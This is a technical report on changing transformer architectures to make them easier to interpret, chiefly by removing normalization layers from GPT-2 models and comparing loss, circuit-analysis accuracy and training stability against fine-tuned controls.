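# Modifying model architecture to make neural networks easier to interpret

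## How a transformer is built and which parts hinder analysis

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its designers choose the form of the arithmetic, and a training procedure sets the weights. The trained network often works well even though nobody can explain how. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work back from the weights, and from the numbers the network computes along the way, to a procedure that a person can follow. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

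Most interpretability research develops tools for looking inside networks as they are, but a smaller body of work changes the networks themselves. Some standard parts make analysis much harder, so researchers remove, replace or constrain them and then analyse the result. In this report, "original model" means the ordinary trained network and "edited model" means the changed version. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and group such work under the name "interpretability-by-design". They add that these techniques make a model easier to analyse but still far from transparent.

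Nearly all of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. It is tiny by current standards, with 124 million weights, but remains popular in interpretability research. The steps below use the example text "Rome is the capital of" and follow the description of the standard design in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

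The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector: in GPT-2 Small, a list of 768 numbers. (It also adds a vector that encodes the token's position.) This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector from which every layer reads and to which it adds its output. Each layer has an attention half and an MLP half:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

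GPT-2 Small has 12 such layers. Each one adds to the vector instead of overwriting it, so a layer can cancel an earlier layer's contribution only by adding the negative of that contribution.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the last token, "of", a head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token so far, which gives a high score where the two vectors point the same way. After a fixed rescaling, a function called softmax turns the scores $s_j$ into weights:

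$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are all positive and add up to 1. For instance, scores of 4, 1 and 0 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "of". If most of the weight falls on "Rome", information about Rome reaches the position where the model makes its prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over, so researchers can study the two separately.

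The MLP, or feed-forward layer, handles each token's vector on its own. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, an activation function acts on each of these separately, and a second matrix brings the result back to 768. The simplest common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 has a smoother relative called GELU. Each of the 3,072 values is a neuron, and the whole layer is a sum over neurons:

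$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Here $w^{\text{in}}_u$ is the pattern that switches neuron $u$ on, $w^{\text{out}}_u$ is the vector it adds to the residual stream, and $g$ is the activation function.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The loss is measured in nats, and it is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 1. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports an average loss of 3.10 nats for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. That corresponds to a geometric mean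 probability of about 4.5 percent for the correct token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A rise of 0.05 nats lowers that mean by about a twentieth of its value.

A normalization layer comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the unembedding. It divides the token's vector by a measure of the vector's size, which keeps training stable.

### What addition makes possible

Leave normalization aside for a moment. The final vector is then the plain sum of the embedding and everything the layers added. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same answer as multiplying each term and adding afterwards, so the logit of any token $w$ splits up in the same way:

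$$\text{logit}(w) = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m \cdot u_w$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs at the last position, and $u_w$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $w$. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so the logit of "Italy" is a sum of 157 terms, and anybody can sort them by size. Elhage and colleagues take the idea further. Since layers communicate only through the residual stream, multiplying one layer's output matrix by a later layer's input matrix gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote. No text has to go through the model for that.

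Direct logit attribution reads off a single term of the sum. If a head's output has a dot product of 2 with the column for "Italy", the method attributes 2 logits of the prediction to that head. This is an estimate of the head's direct effect, which one measures by subtracting the head's output from the final vector, rerunning the last normalization and the unembedding, and recording the change while every other layer's output stays fixed. Direct logit attribution skips the rerun and treats the final normalization scale as fixed, which makes it much less accurate in GPT-2.

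### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a very small one in a model trained on Python code. This circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote, another separates single from double quotes, and an attention head carries the quote type to the end of the string.

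Researchers usually test an explanation of how a model works by ablation, which means switching a part off by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. When Gao and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuits, the models still performed the tasks, but performance collapsed when they ablated only the few nodes inside. The circuits were therefore sufficient and necessary on those tasks. Gao and colleagues still call averaging an imperfect measure of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model performs. Setting activations to zero can also push a network into states it never enters on real text. Ferrando and colleagues also describe self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing part and make it look less important than it was.

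Activation patching swaps in a real alternative. The researcher runs the model on two matched texts, copies one activation from one run into the other, and lets the later layers recompute. In the example that Ferrando and colleagues draw, copying a single MLP output flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France", which is good evidence that this output carried the country. If $M$ is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two logits, and the patch changes an activation from $a$ to $a'$, the effect is

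$$\Delta = M(a') - M(a).$$

Each component needs a run of its own, for every pair of texts. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which $M$ changes as $a$ begins to move:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) shows how to score every connection in a network with two forward runs and one backward run. The scores are inexact because they rely on gradients, which give only a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. For example, a ReLU neuron's input may be well below zero in one text and well above zero in the other. The gradient taken at the first text is zero, so attribution patching gives the input no credit, even though patching in the value from the second text would switch the neuron on. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error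 to the quadratic term, the first term that the linear approximation leaves out. In a GPT-2 experiment from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80 percent of the error.

### Superposition

All these methods work better when the parts of the network have recognisable functions, but single neurons often don't have one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions, so each neuron helps represent several.

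*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies very small networks that have to store five features in two dimensions. At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular, so the features have to overlap. If they are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, and a reading along one feature's direction also picks up about 0.31 of a neighbouring feature's value. This interference does little harm if two features are rarely present together, so sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, are well suited to this kind of storage.

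Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the network has enough neurons to represent them separately, so such a neuron doesn't prove that the network had too few. But nothing in the standard design discourages superposition. Almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues therefore force most of the weights to zero.

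### Three parts that get in the way

Normalization prevents the logits from being split cleanly into a sum of separate contributions, because every component affects the length by which the layer divides. For example, the vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5, and dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a head adds 12 to the third entry, the length rises to 13 and the division gives (0.23, 0.31, 0.92). The first two entries fall by more than half, although the head changed only the third. A real transformer normalizes before every layer, so nearly every component affects nearly every later one through the shared scale. Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their analysis because it can be merged into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", and many researchers since have frozen the scale at its value in the run they were studying. Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove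 GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that nobody knew whether these layers also had a function of their own, such as regulating how confident the model's predictions are.

The activation function also makes an MLP harder to analyze. Without it, the MLP's two matrices would multiply into one, and a researcher could read from the weights alone what the layer does to any input. With it, the layer's effect depends on which neurons the input switches on, and 3,072 ReLU neurons allow $2^{3072}$ combinations in principle. Elhage and colleagues restricted themselves to models without MLPs partly because they had made so little headway with these layers. However, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which is what makes single neurons sensible to examine, and removing it would lose this advantage. In the residual stream, by contrast, no operation singles out individual coordinates,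 so one could rotate all of them, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same predictions.

Softmax makes attention hard to analyze because an exponential is never zero, so every earlier token gets some weight. For the last token of a 512-token text, the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small produce 73,728 attention weights, all positive. Most are tiny, but 500 tokens with a weight of 0.001 each make up half the total weight in a head's average, so an analyst can't ignore the small ones without checking what they add up to.

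### Three ways to get an edited model, and what to do with one

Fine-tuning the original model takes the least compute. The architecture is changed, and the model is then trained briefly so that the remaining weights can adjust. Heimersheim removed the normalization layers of GPT-2 Small this way in about two hours on one GPU. Because the edited model starts from the original's weights, there is some reason to expect its internals to be similar.

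Training from scratch allows much more drastic changes, because the network never has to recover from losing a part it relied on. Gao and colleagues trained most of their sparse models this way. The drawback is that such a model does not correspond to any particular original model.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model tied to an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each MLP, they placed a "bridge", a pair of small learned maps that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective rewarded accurate translation. It also rewarded hybrid runs, which start in one model and switch to the other partway, for matching the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change a readable activation in the sparse model and carry the change across the bridge to see whether the dense model responds as expected.

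The standard an edited model must meet depends on how researchers use it. If they study it for its own sake, it only needs to be competent and easier to interpret. Heimersheim argues that fully understanding any capable language model would be a major success, whether or not the findings apply elsewhere. If researchers use the edited model as a stand-in for the original, their findings must also hold in the original. Heimersheim left open whether they do, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution with their own models, whose internals resemble those of the originals but don't match them exactly.

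The last use is to deploy the edited model in place of the original, so accuracy and running cost are decisive. Heimersheim doesn't expect production models to drop normalization, since even a 0.05-nat increase in loss is significant by industry standards. Gao and colleagues think networks as sparse as theirs are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones.

### The fine-tuned control

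Fine-tuning changes a model even when no parts are removed, so comparing the original with the edited model mixes the effect of the edit with the effect of the extra training. To separate the two, researchers can use a fine-tuned control, a copy of the original that gets the same extra training and keeps all its parts. Heimersheim's results for GPT-2 Small show how much this control matters. The figures for the first two datasets are losses, so lower is better. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue.

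| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.56% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.01% |
| Edited (no normalization) | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.51% |

Removing normalization raised the model's loss on OpenWebText by 0.034 nats, compared with a control that had the same fine-tuning but kept normalization. The edited model still did 0.095 nats better than the original because Heimersheim fine-tuned on a different section of OpenWebText, and that training improved the control by 0.129 nats. On The Pile, a broader text collection on which the extra training made almost no difference, removing normalization raised the loss by 0.050 nats.

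The same confusion can arise over what happens inside the model. Baroni and colleagues ablated three neurons that affect the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, and found the effect much weaker in their control, which kept every normalization layer. Without the control, they would have attributed all of that weakening to removing the layers. The control isn't perfectly matched, because only the edited models were trained with an extra loss term that evens out the sizes of the residual vectors. Differences between the edited models and the control therefore reflect both the removal and the extra term.

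A model trained from scratch has no original to fine-tune, so it requires a different comparison. Gao and colleagues paired each sparse model with a dense one that had about the same loss after training, and compared the sizes of the circuits the two models needed for the same tasks.

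## Replacing normalization layers with a fixed scale

Most of what a normalization layer does to a token's vector causes an analyst no trouble, because the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb it. The exception is the division by the vector's own size, which varies between tokens. If every token's vector had the same size, a constant could replace the division, and the weights could absorb the whole layer. Removing normalization from a trained model mostly means fine-tuning it until it works well enough with a constant in place of the division.

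### What the neighbouring weights can absorb

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. It takes a vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2}$$

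The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. (Real implementations add a tiny constant under the root so that they never divide by zero.) Newer families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen use RMSNorm, which leaves out the average and the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{r(x)} \odot \gamma, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The output of a normalization layer always goes straight into a matrix: the query, key and value matrices, the first matrix of an MLP, or the unembedding. Call that matrix $W$ and its bias $b$. Subtracting the average is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, and applying the gain is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix $D$ with the entries of $\gamma$. So

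$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,(W D P)\,x + (W\beta + b).$$

A researcher can compute $WDP$ and $W\beta + b$ once, store them as the new weights and bias, and discard the centring, the gain and the old bias without changing the network's predictions. As Heimersheim notes, LayerNorm and RMSNorm then become the same operation, division by the vector's standard deviation.

The division by $\sigma(x)$ can't be folded into $W$, because $\sigma(x)$ varies between tokens and $W$ doesn't. For example, LayerNorm without gain or bias turns (1, 3), which has average 2 and standard deviation 1, into (−1, 1). It also turns (2, 6), which has average 4 and standard deviation 2, into (−1, 1). Doubling the input of a matrix always doubles the output, so no matrix can reproduce LayerNorm.

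If a constant $\bar\sigma$ replaces $\sigma(x)$, the factor $1/\bar\sigma$ can be folded into $W$ along with the rest of the normalization. Earlier measurements gave some reason to think a constant could work, because the standard deviation in GPT-2 varies little from one text to the next, except at the first token of a text and at the marker that separates documents, where it is much larger.

### Freezing one layer at a time

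Heimersheim measured $\bar\sigma$ for all 25 normalization layers of GPT-2 Small, substituted all the constants at once and fine-tuned the model, but it never recovered. The loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20 nats, compared with 10.8 nats for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary.

Normalization layers correct errors of scale, so a vector that arrives ten percent too long leaves at the standard length. A frozen layer passes the error on. The next attention layer or MLP then receives an oversized input and may produce an oversized output, and the constants in later layers, measured on the intact model, no longer fit. As a rough illustration, if the vector grew ten percent too much at each of the 24 layers inside the blocks, it would end up almost ten times too long. Baroni and colleagues, who later extended the method to the larger GPT-2 models, attribute their failed runs to this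 mismatch between the frozen standard deviation and the real one.

Heimersheim therefore freezes the layers one by one and lets the model adjust in between. His best run starts with 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on OpenWebText, at 491,520 tokens per step. He then freezes the normalization before each MLP, from the first block to the last, at intervals of 20 steps. Next he freezes the normalization before attention, in two parts. The query, key and value matrices all read the same normalized vector, but they can use different scales. He fixes the scale for the queries and keys first and for the values later, because the model turned out to be more sensitive to freezing the values. The normalization before the unembedding comes last, at step 1,040. With the split, freezing the 25 layers takes 37 stages. Freezing a layer can make the loss jump, in some runs to about 20, before it falls back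 to roughly its old level.

For most of the training run, the first token and the document marker have a separate, larger constant. With these exceptions, the constant still depends on the token, so Heimersheim removes them at steps 1,060 and 1,160 of 1,200.

This recipe also worked for GPT-2 Medium. On GPT-2 Large and XL the gradients exploded, most often while Baroni and colleagues were freezing the scale for the value matrices. In some runs the gradients grew over several steps, and spacing the removals further apart helped. In others the network failed within a single step. Larger batches and a tuned learning rate made both kinds of failure rarer, but two changes to the method itself helped more.

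One difference is how the constant is chosen. Heimersheim calculated each $\bar\sigma$ in advance from 16 texts. But fine-tuning keeps changing the weights, so this value can be far from the current standard deviation by the time a layer's normalization is replaced, and substituting it then disrupts the network. Baroni and colleagues instead keep a moving average of the standard deviation during training, weighted toward recent batches. They first tried using the value from the current small batch, but a badly shuffled batch could give an unrepresentative number.

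The other change was to train the model to do without a separate constant for the first token. Baroni and colleagues found that a bug in the original code had kept this constant from being applied correctly. Fixing the bug made the removals smoother, but withdrawing the constant at the end then almost always caused a spike in the loss from which the model didn't recover. So they added an auxiliary loss to the usual cross-entropy. It penalizes the squared difference between the first token's standard deviation and that of the other tokens, measured just before the final normalization layer. An earlier version of their procedure without this term worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on larger models.

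The new schedule is also much faster. In GPT-2 Small, the last normalization layer is removed at step 104, and the released model comes from step 300. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, so it needs 145 removals, which take until step 722, and its released model comes from step 800. XL has about 12 times as many weights as Small but needed only 2.7 times as many steps of about the same size. Baroni and colleagues say they have too few runs to fit a reliable scaling law. Even with both changes, the procedure is still unstable, and they often had to restart from a saved checkpoint.

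### Losses from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 XL

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) lists the losses of these edited models beside those of the fine-tuned controls. The filtered version of The Pile leaves out every sequence containing a token that never occurs in OpenWebText, such as the tab character. All figures are in nats.

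| Model | OpenWebText: control | edited | The Pile: control | edited | Filtered Pile: control | edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, removing normalization raises the loss by 0.067 nats in GPT-2 Small and by 0.014 to 0.025 in the larger models. On the filtered Pile, the gap is about 0.06 for Small and Medium and less than 0.02 for Large and XL. These results don't suggest that larger models depend more on normalization, at least for text that resembles their fine-tuning data. On the unfiltered Pile, the gap grows with size, from 0.034 for Small to 0.083 for Medium and 0.127 for Large, and is far larger for XL. Part of the problem comes from the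 fine-tuning data, since GPT-2 Large's control, which kept all its normalization layers, does worse on The Pile than the control for the smaller GPT-2 Medium.

The comparison with the original models depends even more on the text. On OpenWebText, the edited GPT-2 Small has a slightly lower loss than the original (3.08 against 3.10), as Heimersheim's did. On the filtered Pile, Baroni and colleagues list loss increases of 0.086, 0.096, 0.081 and 0.025 nats for GPT-2 Small, Medium, Large and XL. These increases are larger than the gaps to the controls in the table, so they are evidently relative to the original models. For GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning on web pages accounts for nearly all of the 0.081 increase, and removing normalization adds only 0.009.

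More training doesn't close the remaining gap. Heimersheim's 1,000-step run on GPT-2 Small reached a loss of 3.014 on OpenWebText, and his 2,450-step run reached 3.010. Over roughly the same range, the control's loss fell from 2.989 to 2.978, so the gap grew slightly, from 0.025 to 0.032. This is a loose test, because the longer run used much of its extra time to remove the layers more slowly. In his two runs with a decaying learning rate, the loss began to rise towards the end, long after he had removed the last normalization layer, and he could not explain why. Baroni and colleagues describe the gap in their models as small but consistent.

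They have since narrowed their conclusion. They first concluded that LayerNorm does not play a large role in language modelling. In a September 2025 workshop version, Baroni and colleagues wrote instead that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable language modelling performance at inference, when a trained model is in use. The version for the 2026 ICLR conference limits the claim to "these models" and has a new title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. That wording fits the evidence better, because the largest of these models has 1.5 billion weights, and a model trained to work without normalization doesn't show that the original made no use of it. Freezing the scales of the original GPT-2 Small without fine-tuning stops it from working altogether.

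### The XL model's failure on The Pile

The edited GPT-2 XL predicts almost all of The Pile about as well as the original does, with close to the same loss at the median and at the 99.9th percentile. Its average loss is 130 nats because of three sequences out of 10,000. If these sequences account for the whole excess, their loss averages more than 400,000 nats per token. At single tokens, the loss goes as high as 5 million nats.

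One of the three is a court opinion containing a form feed, the control character for a page break. The other two are a Go source file and a C++ header, both indented with tabs. None of the fine-tuning texts contained form feeds or tabs. In the Go file, the loss first exceeds 50 at a tab near the beginning. It later jumps to about 600,000 and then stays in the thousands or far higher.

A model with a final normalization layer can't produce losses like these. Before the gain and bias, that layer gives every vector the same length, $\sqrt{d}$, so no logit can exceed a fixed limit, whatever the input. A constant scale sets no such limit, so if an unfamiliar character produces an oversized vector in an early layer, later layers can produce larger and larger outputs, and the logits grow with them. The correct token's logit can then be hundreds of thousands below the top one. Baroni and colleagues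 haven't established the cause, and they name the removal procedure as another possible contributor.

The practical risk for interpretability research is small, since a researcher would notice losses this large at once. But the failure does show that a constant scale can fail on unfamiliar text. The constant is an average over familiar text, and fine-tuning only trains the network to keep its vectors near that average on similar text.

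### TaperNorm and the role of the final layer

Kanavalau and colleagues remove normalization from many layers at once, but gradually. Their TaperNorm layer mixes ordinary normalization with a fixed scaling:

$$\text{TaperNorm}(x) = g\,\frac{x}{r(x)} \odot \gamma \;+\; (1-g)\,c\,x \odot \tilde\gamma$$

A gate $g$, shared by all the layers being removed, starts at 1, where the formula is plain RMSNorm. After a warm-up period it falls smoothly to 0, where only a fixed multiplication is left, and that folds into the next matrix. (For GPT-2 they use a LayerNorm version of the same formula.) At the end of the warm-up, $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$, and each layer sets its constant $c$ to the value that brings the two halves of the formula closest together:

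$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2 / r(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x\odot\gamma\rVert^2\big]}$$

This is an average of $1/r(x)$ that gives long vectors more weight than short ones. The constant then stays fixed while the gains continue to train.

The layer before the unembedding turned out to be different from the rest. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only rival a logit of 0. The correct token gets a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. If the final vector doubles in length and no normalization follows, the logits become 4 and 0, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.018. The model has learned nothing new about the text, but the loss is lower. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that this pressure exists whenever the correct token is in the lead. If $p$ is its probability, $m$ its lead over the nearest rival and $\ell$ the loss,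 then

$$\nabla_x \ell \cdot x \;\le\; -(1-p)\,m \;<\; 0,$$

so a training step that lowers the loss also lengthens $x$. With a final normalization layer the left-hand side is exactly zero (ignoring the tiny constant under the root), because lengthening the vector doesn't change the logits at all. The final layer therefore acts as an anchor for the scale. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed it without a substitute, the logits grew rapidly during training, which they call "logit chasing".

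TaperNorm's substitute is a penalty $\lambda\,(s(x) - s_{\text{target}})^2$ on the size $s(x)$ of the final vector, with a target taken from the warm-up period. This penalty pulls the size toward a fixed number, whereas the auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues only makes the vectors for a text's tokens similar in size, so they can all still grow together.

One of Heimersheim's less successful runs fits this account. He froze every normalization layer inside the blocks at step 50 and the final one at step 300. The model recovered, but only to a loss of 3.130 on OpenWebText, compared with 3.000 in his best run. When he froze all the layers at once, including the final one, the model did not recover.

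Kanavalau and colleagues trained small transformers on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, with six random seeds per configuration. In a model with 30 million weights, tapering the normalization inside the blocks raised the loss from 1.277 to 1.286, and tapering the final normalization layer as well raised it to 1.287. With 1 million weights, the corresponding losses were 2.154, 2.185 and 2.193. Removing the final normalization layer therefore adds little to the loss if the penalty is in place, but it makes training less reliable, since at 9 million weights they left one of the six runs out of the average because its loss was unusually high.

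On OpenWebText, the tapered GPT-2 models perform about as well as those of Baroni and colleagues. With all normalization removed, GPT-2 Large has a loss of 2.623, against 2.624 for its control, while XL has a loss of 2.531, slightly worse than the 2.505 from removing one layer at a time. The difference is far larger on the unfiltered Pile, where the earlier XL model had a loss of 130. The tapered XL model has a loss of 2.530 there if it keeps the final normalization layer and 2.650 if it doesn't. The 2.650 is still well above the control's 2.467, but it shows that GPT-2 XL can process this text without any normalization and avoid the earlier failure. This suggests that the removal procedure at least partly caused that failure, though the two methods differ in both the schedule and the extra loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate which was responsible.

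Kanavalau and colleagues prefer to keep the final normalization layer. It runs only once per token, so removing the others already gives nearly all the speedup, which was 15 to 18 percent in their 30-million-weight model. An interpretability researcher would give priority to removing the final layer, because it is the one that prevents the logits from being split into a plain sum.

### Dynamic Tanh

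All these methods train the network with normalization at first, even if only briefly. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replace the layers before training begins. They had plotted LayerNorm's inputs against its outputs in trained transformers for images and speech. The plot for a single token is a straight line, because the layer divides all the token's coordinates by the same number. But tokens with extreme values have a larger standard deviation and therefore a flatter line, so in the deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve. About 99 percent of the points lie in the nearly straight middle of the S, and the layer compresses the more extreme values.

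The function tanh has that shape. It leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones to just below 1 or just above −1. Dynamic Tanh uses it directly:

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is a single learned number for the whole layer. In the trained networks, it correlated closely with one over the standard deviation of the layer's inputs, so Dynamic Tanh is close to a frozen scale with a limit on extreme values. Zhu and colleagues also removed the limit by replacing tanh with the identity function. Two image classifiers trained that way reached accuracies of 58.5 and 61.0 percent before training diverged, while the versions with tanh finished at 80.3 and 82.5 percent. A trained GPT-2 can adapt to a constant scale, but a constant scale was not enough to train these classifiers from the start.

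Zhu and colleagues trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens each. The smallest model's final training loss was 1.60 with Dynamic Tanh and 1.59 with RMSNorm, and the largest model's was 1.45 with both. For language models, they had to tune the starting value of $\alpha$, using smaller values for larger models and different values inside and outside attention.

Other groups have had less success with Dynamic Tanh. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) reports a strong drop in performance for a language model with half a billion weights, even with a tuned learning rate. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) reports that higher learning rates made activations grow sharply with depth in a Llama model with 1 billion weights. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), models with 64 million weights trained on 118 million tokens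 had a validation loss of 4.313 with Dynamic Tanh and 3.631 with LayerNorm. With only 1 million tokens, Dynamic Tanh did better, 6.819 against 9.384, because the LayerNorm model had memorized its training text, while tanh limited memorization in the other model. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) got better results than Dynamic Tanh on images and DNA with another S-shaped function, the error function. The Llama results show that Dynamic Tanh can work at scale, but it evidently needs more careful tuning than the layer it replaces.

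Dynamic Tanh also has limited benefits for an analyst. Each output coordinate depends on only one input coordinate, so components don't all affect each other through a shared scale. *SCALAR* (2025) uses Dynamic Tanh in small language models because this property makes it practical to compute how each output of an MLP block changes with each input. But tanh is not linear, so the contributions of separate heads still don't add up after passing through it. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.96, while tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. Dynamic Tanh also treats each coordinate of the residual stream individually, so an analyst can no longer rotate the coordinates freely without changing the predictions.

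### Models with no normalization from the start, and newer architectures

Very small transformers can learn without normalization or a substitute for it. One example is Nabeshima's TinyModel, which has 4 layers and 44 million weights, uses ReLU and was trained on TinyStories. It is available as a Python package for interpretability research (PyPI, *TinyModel*). Before Heimersheim's work, tiny models like this were the only transformer language models without normalization available to study. They can write a simple story but have little of GPT-2's knowledge. The activation function seems to matter more in transformers without normalization. *ReLU's Revival* reports that, in language models without LayerNorm, ReLU improved perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 8.2 percent over GELU.

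There is little evidence on whether normalization layers can be removed from trained models newer than GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues adapted their method to Pythia, a family of open models made for research, but ran out of time to finish. The April 2026 conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still list removal beyond GPT-2 XL as an open question. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removes all 25 normalization layers from a model with a different attention function, which makes the model 0.009 nats worse, but that model is also the size of GPT-2 Small. The TinyStories models of Kanavalau and colleagues are the closest to a current design because they combine RMSNorm with the kinds of MLP and position encoding used in Llama. The largest has 30 million weights, and the researchers note that their experiments don't cover the extreme activations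 that occur in large modern language models.

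## What changes inside a model without normalization

When a constant replaces the division in the final normalization, every logit is exactly the sum of the contributions from the separate heads and MLPs. Baroni and colleagues used their edited GPT-2 models to test how much this helps two standard methods. Direct logit attribution became exact, as they expected, but attribution patching didn't improve. They also found that the first token of a text no longer had an unusually long vector, a small group of neurons no longer affected the output, and the models had become overconfident.

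### Direct logit attribution becomes exact

Let $x$ be the final vector at the last position and $c$ one component's contribution to it. Let $r(x)$ be the size by which the final normalization divides, and $u$ the unembedding column of the token of interest, with the gain folded in. The component's direct effect is the logit with it minus the logit without it:

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{u\cdot x}{r(x)} - \frac{u\cdot (x-c)}{r(x-c)}$$

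Direct logit attribution keeps the scale from the intact run:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{u\cdot c}{r(x)}$$

In a two-dimensional example with RMSNorm, the final vector is (3, 4), one component contributed (0, 4), and the logit depends only on the first coordinate, so $u = (1, 0)$. The component adds nothing to that coordinate, so direct logit attribution gives it 0. But RMSNorm divides the vector by its size, $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.54$, which makes the logit 3/3.54 = 0.85. Without the component, the vector is (3, 0), its size is 2.12 and the logit is 1.41. The component's direct effect is therefore about −0.57, entirely because it increases the vector's size. If a constant replaces the size, the logit is the same with and without the component, so the attribution and the direct effect are both 0.

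Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error:

$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = u\cdot (x-c)\left(\frac{1}{r(x)} - \frac{1}{r(x-c)}\right)$$

The first factor comes from everything except the component. A single head usually supplies only a small part of a logit, so this factor is large compared with the head's own share, and a slight change of scale can affect the logit as much as the head's output does. Suppose a token's logit is 15, and direct logit attribution assigns 0.5 of it to one head. If removing the head shrinks the vector by 2 percent, normalization raises the remaining 14.5 by about 0.3, so the logit falls by only 0.2 instead of 0.5.

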